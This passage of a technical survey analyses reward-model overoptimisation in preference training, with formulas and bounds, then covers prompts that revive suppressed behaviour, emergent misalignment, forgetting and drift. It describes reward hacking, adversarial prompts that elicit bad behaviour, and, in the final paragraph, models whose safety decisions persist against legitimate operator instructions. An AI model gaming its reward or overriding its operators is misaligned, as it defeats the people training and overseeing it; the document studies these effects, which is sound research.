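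Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit. The study used GPT-4's win rates in place of the true reward. Correcting for response length during training did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

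### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a simple model. The true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, every method satisfies

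gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the square-root ceiling from earlier. The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can at most pick the best of these relevant responses, and the highest of m normal draws averages at most σ·√(2·log m) above the mean.

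More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. Increasing pM from 1,000 to one million raises it from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. A KL budget far above log(1 + 2pM) does not raise the ceiling at all, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The researchers tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The peak true reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

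The theory explains why the true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. In the theorem's construction, the learned reward of each response is its expected true reward given the data. A policy's expected learned reward then equals its expected true reward, so optimising harder cannot lower it. This ideal reward gives an average score to a response that nobody has judged, whereas the learned reward in the opening example gives such a response the highest score.

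### A formula for the loss

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact cost of a mistaken reward. Let r be the true reward and e the error, so that the learned reward is r + e. Let π* be the tilted distribution for the true reward and π̂ the one for the learned reward, both with the same β. The loss is the average true reward of π* minus that of π̂. Subtracting the covariance formulas for the two gains gives

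loss = Cov_ref(r, π*/π_ref − π̂/π_ref)

Since π̂ is π* tilted by the error, we can also write this as

loss = −Cov_π*(r, exp(e/β)) / E_π*[exp(e/β)]

The second form shows that an error that is the same for every response causes no loss. The loss is positive when overrated responses tend to be bad ones, and a response's weight grows exponentially with the amount by which it is overrated. Overrating a response by 2 multiplies its weight by exp(10), or about 22,000, at β = 0.2, and by exp(20), or about 485 million, at β = 0.1.

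The loss can also be negative. If the learned reward is twice the true reward, training on it has the same effect as halving β, which raises the average true reward. This is possible because π* maximises the reward minus the penalty, not the reward alone.

The formula requires knowing which responses have which errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a bound that needs only averages over the reference model's responses:

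loss ≤ C·(standard deviation of r)·(root mean square of e)

The constant C is at most exp(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute value of either reward. In the opening example, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the root mean square error is 0.02. At β = 0.1, the bound on the loss is about 970,000, while the actual loss is 0.69. The bound falls below 1 only when β is above about 0.28. It proves that the loss goes to zero as the error does, but a developer could not use it to choose a penalty.

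Mroueh proves a ceiling whose shape resembles the experimental curves. The theorem assumes that a certain average of the learned reward's overestimate is at least δ times the KL divergence of π*. The true gain is then at most

√(2σ²·KL(π̂‖π_ref)) − δ·KL(π*‖π_ref)

If the two divergences are similar, this has the form d·(a − b·d), like the best-of-N curve. However, the theorem assumes the growing overestimate, so it does not explain where the overestimate comes from.

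### Averaging several reward models

Some errors in the learned reward cause no decline. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed across responses, the loss formula gives zero at any fixed β, because overrated responses are on average no worse than others.

The error still accounts for part of the KL divergence. The policy moves by (σ² + s²)/(2β²) nats, of which only σ²/(2β²) goes towards better responses. For a given KL divergence, the true gain is therefore σ/√(σ² + s²) times the ceiling, or 71% of it if s = σ. Gao and colleagues prove a related result, that the true reward always rises with the learned reward when the errors are independent and normal. The declines in true reward in their experiments must therefore have another cause.

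Averaging n reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to s²/n. With s = σ, using four models raises the fraction from 71% to 89%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more general version. If the reward models are trained independently by the same process and all rewards are bounded, the expected difference between the policy's true reward and the value it would have with the process's average reward shrinks as 1/√n. The proof applies the bound above to the gap between the ensemble's reward and that average, so the result includes the same enormous constant and can't be used to decide how many models to train.

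Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share. If half the error variance in the normal example is common to all models, no ensemble gets above 82% of the ceiling. In the opening example, if one of five models overrates the flawed response and the others score it correctly, the response's average score is −0.6 and training suppresses it. If all five overrate it, its average score is still 1, and the policy produces it 69% of the time at β = 0.1.

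Shared errors are likely in practice, because developers often build all the reward models from the same pretrained model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who did not run experiments with ensembles, use this to explain the "herding" that Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024, in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty may fail completely if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this for heavy-tailed rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

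Suppose that the true reward has thin tails but errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed. Then some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but almost no gain in true reward. The proof constructs them directly:

1. Let F(t) be the probability that the reference model's response has a learned reward above t. Raise the total probability of these responses to c/t, without changing their relative proportions.
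2. The average learned reward rises by roughly c or more, because each response that gained probability scores at least t.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/F(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.
4. The true reward has thin tails, so a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny change in its average.

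The next table uses the tail from the earlier section on the KL penalty, F(t) = exp(−√t), with c = 10. The true reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, so the square-root ceiling limits its gain:

| Threshold t | Probability above t after the change | Rise in learned reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | at least 10 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
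| 1 million | 0.001% | at least 10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 100 million | 0.00001% | at least 10 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training leads to them, and the earlier doubts about heavy tails in practice apply here too. Kwa and colleagues think the risk is greater when developers adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target. They argue, but do not prove, that making a rare exploit more extreme could then raise the learned reward with less KL divergence than improving ordinary responses would.

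### Light-tailed errors and independence

The opposite result holds when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The published proof has a gap, since one step assumes the conclusion, but there is a short direct argument when both tails are thinner than any exponential. The tilt splits into two factors:

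exp((r + e)/β) = exp(r/β)·exp(e/β)

Because e is independent of r, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels when we normalise. The true reward then has the same distribution as if we had trained on it directly.

Independence is a strong condition, but the weaker condition that errors average zero at every level of true reward is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Nearly all responses with extremely high learned rewards are then mediocre ones with large positive errors. As a developer raises the learned reward required to keep a response, the average true reward of the responses kept approaches 1 (the paper gives 0) instead of growing without limit.

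A small change to this example produces overoptimisation. Suppose the noise affects only bad responses, those with true rewards between −2 and −1. As the penalty weakens, the optimal policy's average true reward rises from 0 to 0.72 at β = 1, then falls to −0.60 at β = 0.5. The errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, but under a weak penalty the optimal policy favours the bad responses whose rewards are overestimated.

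### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other called Starling-7B, to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the language model Llama-7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

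Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.24, and Llama's probability of producing it was roughly exp(−1,340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. If rewards were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the average by more than five standard deviations. The search therefore found no way to gain a large reward with little KL divergence, as the theorem describes.

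This evidence is reassuring but limited. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tests measured the tails of the learned reward, not of its error. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward. If the errors were light-tailed and independent, there would be no overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it in OpenAI's reward models. Kwa and colleagues favour dependence as the explanation, although OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails than the two open ones.

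### Best-of-N with a wrong reward

Best-of-N uses only the order of the learned rewards, so its behaviour depends on how good the responses are at each rank. As in the earlier derivation of its KL divergence, let u be a response's rank from 0 to 1, here by learned reward, and let g(u) be the average true reward at that rank. The average true reward of best-of-N is

f(N) = ∫ g(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

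Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible outcomes as N grows. The true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. It ends in decline if g falls among the top-ranked responses. A decline is not inevitable, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite this work as proof that it is.

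Khalaf and colleagues also state that f changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, but this claim is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 at ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and between 0.9999 and 0.999999, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward under best-of-N is then 0.60 at N = 3, 0.01 at N = 100, 0.90 at N = 100,000 and almost zero at N = 10 million. A developer who stopped increasing N at the first peak would miss a much higher one.

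A narrower version of the claim is correct. Integrating by parts gives the slope of f:

df/dN = ∫ g′(u)·(−log u)·u^N du

As N grows, the factor u^N shifts weight towards higher ranks, so the slope of best-of-N's true reward in N can change sign at most as many times as g′ does. If the true reward changes direction at most once as the learned rank rises, then the true reward from best-of-N also changes direction at most once as N grows.

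Best-of-N offers some protection because it makes no response more than N times as common. In the example with warm responses, best-of-32 gives the flawed response only 0.3% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.49, compared with a peak of 0.43 for the tilted distribution. But with N = 10,000, the average is −0.45. Best-of-N also doesn't always beat the alternatives, since reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

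If the learned reward is never wrong by more than ε, then for any N, best-of-N picks a response whose true reward is within 2ε of the best among the N draws. This is because the learned reward can overrate the chosen response by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. Mroueh uses the same assumption to prove an upper bound on the true gain. In the opening example, the average error is tiny but the largest error is 2, so neither result helps.

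### When to stop

For the tilted distribution, the peak has a simple description. As the penalty weakens, the average true reward changes at the rate

d E_π̂[r] / d(1/β) = Cov_π̂(r, learned reward)

The true reward rises as long as it is positively correlated with the learned reward among the current policy's own responses to a prompt, and it falls once the correlation turns negative. In the example with warm responses, the covariance is 0.04 at β = 0.2, about zero at β = 0.13 and −0.04 at β = 0.1. The correlation can be high among the reference model's responses and still turn negative later.

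Khalaf and colleagues use similar conditions in their HedgeTune method, which finds the best N from a sample of responses with both true and learned scores. It also tunes soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one at random with weights exp(learned reward/β) instead of always taking the top one. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the learned reward wrong for only the top-scoring 5%. Once N reached about 50, tuned soft best-of-N gave about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

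They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, with 25% of the labels flipped in some runs. When the true reward peaked and then fell, stopping at the peak avoided the decline. In some runs the learned reward conflicted with the true one from the start, and the best choice was to leave the language model unchanged.

This kind of tuning relies on samples from the reference model, which may not include the responses that cause trouble. In the opening example, 1,000 samples miss the flawed response 90% of the time. Sampling the trained model makes it easier to find. At β = 0.2, the flawed response makes up 1.5% of the trained model's responses, so 100 samples have a 77% chance of including it.

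Developers can therefore check the model at several points during training. Suppose people compare responses from each of ten checkpoints with responses from the reference model, 1,000 times per checkpoint. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, implies with 95% confidence that all ten measured win rates are within 5.5 percentage points of the true ones. The checkpoint with the highest measured win rate then has a true win rate at most 11 points below the best of the ten. This guarantee needs no assumptions about the learned reward's errors, but it requires 10,000 new human judgements and doesn't cover policies between or beyond the checkpoints.

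### What each remedy needs

The remedies depend on different knowledge of the error. The table applies them to the opening example, in which KL-penalised training with β = 0.1 gives the flawed response 69% of the time:

| Remedy | What the developer needs to know | How often the policy gives the flawed response |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty, β = 0.2 | How rare the overrated responses are, and by how much the reward overrates them | 1.5% |
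| Best-of-N with N = 100 | How rare the overrated responses are | 1.0% |
| Adding a chi-squared penalty, β = 0.1 | The mean squared error on the reference model's responses | 0.09% |
| Averaging five reward models, β = 0.1 | Whether the models make different mistakes | Almost never if one model is wrong, 69% if all five are |
| Clipping rewards to at most 1, β = 0.1 | The highest reward that a response can deserve | 69% |
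| Stopping early | The true reward of the current policy, from new labels | Depends on the stopping point |

Clipping doesn't change the mistaken score of 1 here because it is within the normal range. Clipping does rule out heavy tails, since a bounded reward cannot have them. Kwa and colleagues warn that it can also remove real differences. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

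## Do the guarantees hold for prompts outside the training set?

The tilted distribution is the best policy for a single prompt. Real training maximises an average over the prompts in the training set:

average over prompts x of [ E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) ], with both terms measured on x

This formula does not include prompts outside the training set. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training also changes its behaviour on those prompts, and nothing in the objective limits that change. If the model stored a separate distribution for every prompt, training would leave its behaviour on those prompts unchanged.

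### What an average hides

Suppose a prompt makes up one in 10,000 of the training prompts, and training raises the probability of one response to it from exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, to 1. The KL divergence on this prompt is 10 nats, but it adds only 0.001 nats to the average over all training prompts.

The penalised objective handles this case correctly, because averaging over prompts scales down the reward and the penalty by the same factor. But a small average KL divergence only limits the share of prompts on which the model's responses can change a lot. If the average is 0.1 nats, the divergence can be 10 nats or more on at most 1% of prompts.

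On prompts where someone has measured it, the KL divergence does limit the change in behaviour. For any score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives

change in average score ≤ average over prompts of √(KL/2)

*TMS* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method, proves a version with twice this constant. A divergence of 0.02 nats on every prompt allows a change of at most 0.1, but at 2 nats the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The inequality applies only when the divergence and the score are measured on the same prompts. If the rare prompt made up 10% of another group's questions, that group's average divergence would be 1 nat instead of 0.001, and its average score could fall by 0.1.

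### Bounds for new prompts from the same source

A generalisation bound limits how much results on a sample of prompts can differ from the average over all prompts from the same source. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives one from algorithmic stability. If replacing one training prompt barely changes the objective on any prompt, the policy cannot depend much on which prompts were in the training set. The argument is similar to the one that limits a single label's influence, but it applies to prompts.

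They prove that a policy trained on n prompts falls short of the best penalised objective by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The true reward is linear in known features, and training uses it directly, so there is no preference learning.
- The policy is the tilted distribution for some linear reward.
- The training prompts cover the features of every possible prompt and response, apart from a remainder that shrinks as 1/n.

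The guarantee depends mostly on the last assumption. Because training uses the true reward, the policy that is best for all prompts is also optimal on the training prompts. Training can go wrong only in feature directions that the training prompts do not cover, and the last assumption makes those directions negligible.

The bound is too large to be informative for a real model. With a reward range of 1, β = 0.1 and the 31,000 prompts used in the OpenAI project's reinforcement learning stage, the bound at 95% confidence is about 7, even for the most favourable features the formula allows. The reference model is never more than 1 below the optimum, so the bound becomes informative only beyond three million prompts. Stochastic gradient training also needs about n⁴ steps to match the 1/√n rate, or 10¹⁸ steps for 31,000 prompts. The rate may be more useful than the bound, since it matched simulations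 with 24 and 32 dimensions.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow any reward between 0 and 1 and include errors in the learned reward. They bound the gap between the objective that a developer measures and the true one. The developer samples n prompts with K responses each and scores them with the learned reward. To stop a few extreme responses from dominating the KL estimate, the developer also clips each log-ratio log(π/π_ref) to between −τ and τ. The gap has three parts:

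| Source of error | Upper bound | Example with β = 0.1 and τ = 10 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2βτ)·[√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))] | n = 10,000, K = 1, δ = 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Reward shift | √C·s | C = 100, s = 0.1 | 1.0 |
| KL clipping | β·(average amount clipped) | 1% of responses have a log-ratio of 30 | 0.02 |

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, s is the root mean square error of the learned reward on its training distribution, and C is the data coverage coefficient, now calculated over prompts and responses together. Testing more prompts reduces only the sampling error. The reward shift term is the earlier coverage bound, which in this example already equals the whole range of the reward.

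The bound still holds if the preference data come from a different source than the prompts in use, but it gets worse. If one kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of the preference data and 10% of actual use, C can grow by a factor of about 11, and the bound on the reward error by a factor of about 3.3. If the preference data contain no such prompts, the bound is infinite.

The numbers in the table assume that the developer fixed the policy before drawing the test prompts. Picking the best of ten checkpoints on those prompts raises the sampling error only from 0.09 to about 0.12. If the developer instead tests on the training prompts, the policy is effectively chosen from every model that training could have produced. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, the sampling term then exceeds 4,000 if all parameter settings are treated as equally likely beforehand. The theorem is therefore more useful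 for planning tests on fresh prompts than for predicting how training will generalise. Even with fresh prompts, nobody can calculate the reward shift term from comparisons alone, because s measures the distance to the true reward.

Both analyses bound averages over prompts drawn from the same source as the training prompts. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a completely wrong response to a prompt that comes up once in 10,000 times lowers the average reward by at most 0.0001.

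### Can a long prompt bring a behaviour back?

An average is little comfort if someone chooses the prompt deliberately. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring back any behaviour that training has only made rarer. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, treats the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

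P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad component before any prompt. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives

odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Text that the bad component is more likely to produce therefore increases that component's weight. The main assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable. After any amount of text drawn from P₋, their distributions over the next sentence must differ by more than h nats of KL divergence on average (the paper writes β for h). Each sentence from P₋ then adds at least h to the log-odds on average. After n sentences the log-odds are at least about hn − log(1/α), which is positive once n exceeds log(1/α)/h.

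The theorem scores behaviour from −1 to 1 and assumes that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. For any ε above zero, some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is about

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/h

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/h sentences to the prompt needed to elicit it. Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama models suggest that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and h is between 5 and 20. At those values, with ε = 0.1, a prompt of two to seven sentences would be enough.

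Suppose the reference model is such a mixture, and training reaches the exact optimum on every prompt. By the ceiling on odds, training then lowers the odds of any behaviour by a factor of at most exp(R/β), which R/(βh) more sentences can undo. With R = 1 and h = 5, that is two more sentences at β = 0.1 and 20 at β = 0.01. For best-of-N, (log N)/h more sentences can undo the effect, or 1.4 for N = 1,000, even if it selects with a perfect reward.

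Writing the distribution as a mixture is a weak assumption, because any distribution can be split into two parts. The much stronger assumptions are that the bad component stays bad after every prompt and that the two components never become alike. If the difference between them fades as the text gets longer, the required prompt can be much longer than the formula gives.

Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in for P₋, a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Text sampled from the copy changed the original model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to the value from a fitted curve. The estimate of h was five times smaller in the pretrained model. This difference hints that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though the researchers leave this as a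 conjecture.

Proving that such prompts exist does little to show how often they occur. The mixture model partly answers this by bounding their frequency in text drawn from P₊. For such text, the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/α with probability at most α. When log(1/α) is 18, fewer than one in 65 million prompts drawn from P₊ make the bad component at least as likely as the good one.

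By contrast, Wolf and colleagues prove that most prompts drawn from P₋ elicit bad behavior once they are long enough. With h = 20 and their estimate of how much the log-ratio varies, five sentences are enough for 90% of these prompts. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry mainly about users who deliberately imitate the bad component, rather than those who write like the good one. It covers only the model, not a separate filter that checks its inputs or outputs.

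### What happens on other tasks

Ordinary preference training can also change behaviour on prompts that nobody targeted, often for the better. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, on reasoning tasks with a fixed answer format. Given equal amounts of data, models trained with DPO learned the format more slowly at first but did better when the test required a different one. *Thomson* (2026) reports that a first round of DPO improved a language model's reasoning, safety and multilingual performance, with small losses in coding and writing.

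RLHF can also make a model less steerable, meaning less able to adopt another perspective when the prompt calls for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 on questions about values and found this loss during RLHF when it tested the model on held-out questions. Across reward pressures from 5 to 1,000 on the paper's scale, stronger pressure moved the model's default free-text answers further. The loss of steerability depended on how long training lasted, so a developer could not have predicted it from the balance between reward and penalty alone.

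The most dramatic side effects come from supervised fine-tuning on narrow data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples from one field starts to misbehave in others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data, on 168 prompts from outside those fields, with eight answers per prompt. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. It is unclear whether narrow preference data would have effects this large, since DPO and supervised fine-tuning can generalise differently.

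The damage is also uneven across prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activations on particular questions, measured before narrow fine-tuning, how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. This fits the idea that the effects of training spread to prompts the network already represents similarly to the training prompts. An average KL divergence cannot show this pattern.

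*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tried to forecast such side effects on a model's traits. The best forecast for one model assumed that it would have the same side effects as other models trained with the same method and data. Much of the change was unrelated to the target trait. Training that targeted no particular trait produced changes that correlated at 0.58 with those from supervised training on a specific trait.

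### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

The strongest case for KL as a predictor of forgetting comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The researchers trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with different settings, on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. GRPO rewarded only correct answers and had no explicit KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in performance on six unrelated tests.

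At the same performance on the new task, GRPO caused much less forgetting. The KL divergence on the new task's prompts explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models. It explained 96% in a small image-classification experiment, which the researchers could run to convergence. The researchers measured KL(π_ref‖π), which reverses the direction used in the usual penalty.

The image experiment also tested whether the training method itself mattered. Several sets of labels were equally correct, and the researchers calculated the set closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to limit forgetting by finding a solution close to the original model. It finds one because it trains on responses that the model already gives, an advantage that DPO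 on a fixed dataset lacks.

Later comparisons found a weaker link:

| Study | Measure of change | Relation to forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, image classifier | KL on the new task | Explains 96% of the variation |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | KL on the new task | Explains 71% of the variation |
| *Retaining by Doing* (2025) | KL on 100 evaluation examples | Correlation of 0.52, which explains 27% |
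| *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) | KL on the training data | Positive on one dataset, often negative on another |
| *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) | Distance between sampled outputs (not KL) | Two runs with equal change kept 83% and 95% of earlier ability |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve and *Retaining by Doing* fitted a straight line. The negative correlations each come from only six runs, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance. Still, the results agree with the theory. Pinsker's inequality limits the change only on prompts where the KL divergence has been measured, so a measurement on training prompts can predict forgetting on other prompts only to the extent that changes on the two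 sets are correlated.

A more direct approach is to measure the divergence on the prompts that matter. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models on several tasks in sequence and measured the divergence on prompts from the earlier tasks. Its method, which protects selected parameters, kept this divergence well below that of a standard reinforcement learning method. Measuring divergence this way works for known tasks, but no developer can list everything a general-purpose model should still be able to do.

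### Do models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour?

A KL penalty applies only during preference training, and later fine-tuning can undo the results of that training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned RLHF-trained models on school mathematics problems, with settings from mild to aggressive. The models' safety and helpfulness rewards fell as their KL divergence per token from the original RLHF-trained models grew, even though the data had nothing to do with safety.

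Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that such losses reflect a general pull towards pretraining, which they call elasticity. Their theorem treats a model as a compressed version of all its training data and describes what happens when a small new dataset is added. The fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast. But the theorem pools all the data and ignores the order of training, while real models are trained on the alignment data last. It also assumes a particular distribution of probabilities within each dataset.

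In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning. They trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' responses, and earlier checkpoints on later ones'. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, for example 0.167 against 0.235. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earlier checkpoints' responses may be easier to predict.

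A second experiment fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe or positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more safe or positive examples performed better before the second round of training but worse by the end of it. Performance also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Because the second round trained the opposite behavior directly, these results show that fine-tuning is easy to reverse, but not that pretraining causes the model to revert.

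Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a simpler explanation. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example text and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently prefers. Let S be the share of aligned responses, and let N₊ and N₋ measure how concentrated the aligned and the other responses are, as the sum of squared probabilities within each group. In the simplest case of the theory, the second effect pushes S in the direction of

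−S·N₊ + (1 − S)·N₋

Suppose the share of aligned responses, S, is 90% and the others are spread evenly over ten wordings, so N₋ is 0.1. If all the aligned responses use one wording, the push is −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten, it is −0.08. In this simple case, the push vanishes when S = N₋/(N₊ + N₋), which need not be the pretrained level. The formula therefore explains, without giving pretraining any special role, why a narrow behaviour is easy to undo.

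The experiments fit this account. Huang, Chen and Dong trained models on four sets of safe responses, ranging from a fixed template to varied styles, and then on either unsafe or unrelated data. The models started this second stage equally safe, but those trained on less varied responses lost safety faster, even when the later data were unrelated. A few steps of training on harmless data also reversed most emergent misalignment.

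Earlier training still affected models after their behaviour had returned to its starting level. When the researchers repeated the first stage of training on checkpoints whose scores had fallen back to about the original level, models with a longer first stage relearned faster. This held for both safe and misaligned behaviour, so a model that passes a behavioural test may still relearn misaligned behaviour quickly if trained on it again. These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, and it remains open whether the theory extends to DPO or RLHF.

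Models do not always drift back toward their base behavior. In the study of propensities, Qwen3.5-9B became more like its base model after training that targeted no particular behavior. But *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found safety decisions that persisted even when a legitimate operator's instructions called for something else, and further fine-tuning sometimes made those decisions harder to override.
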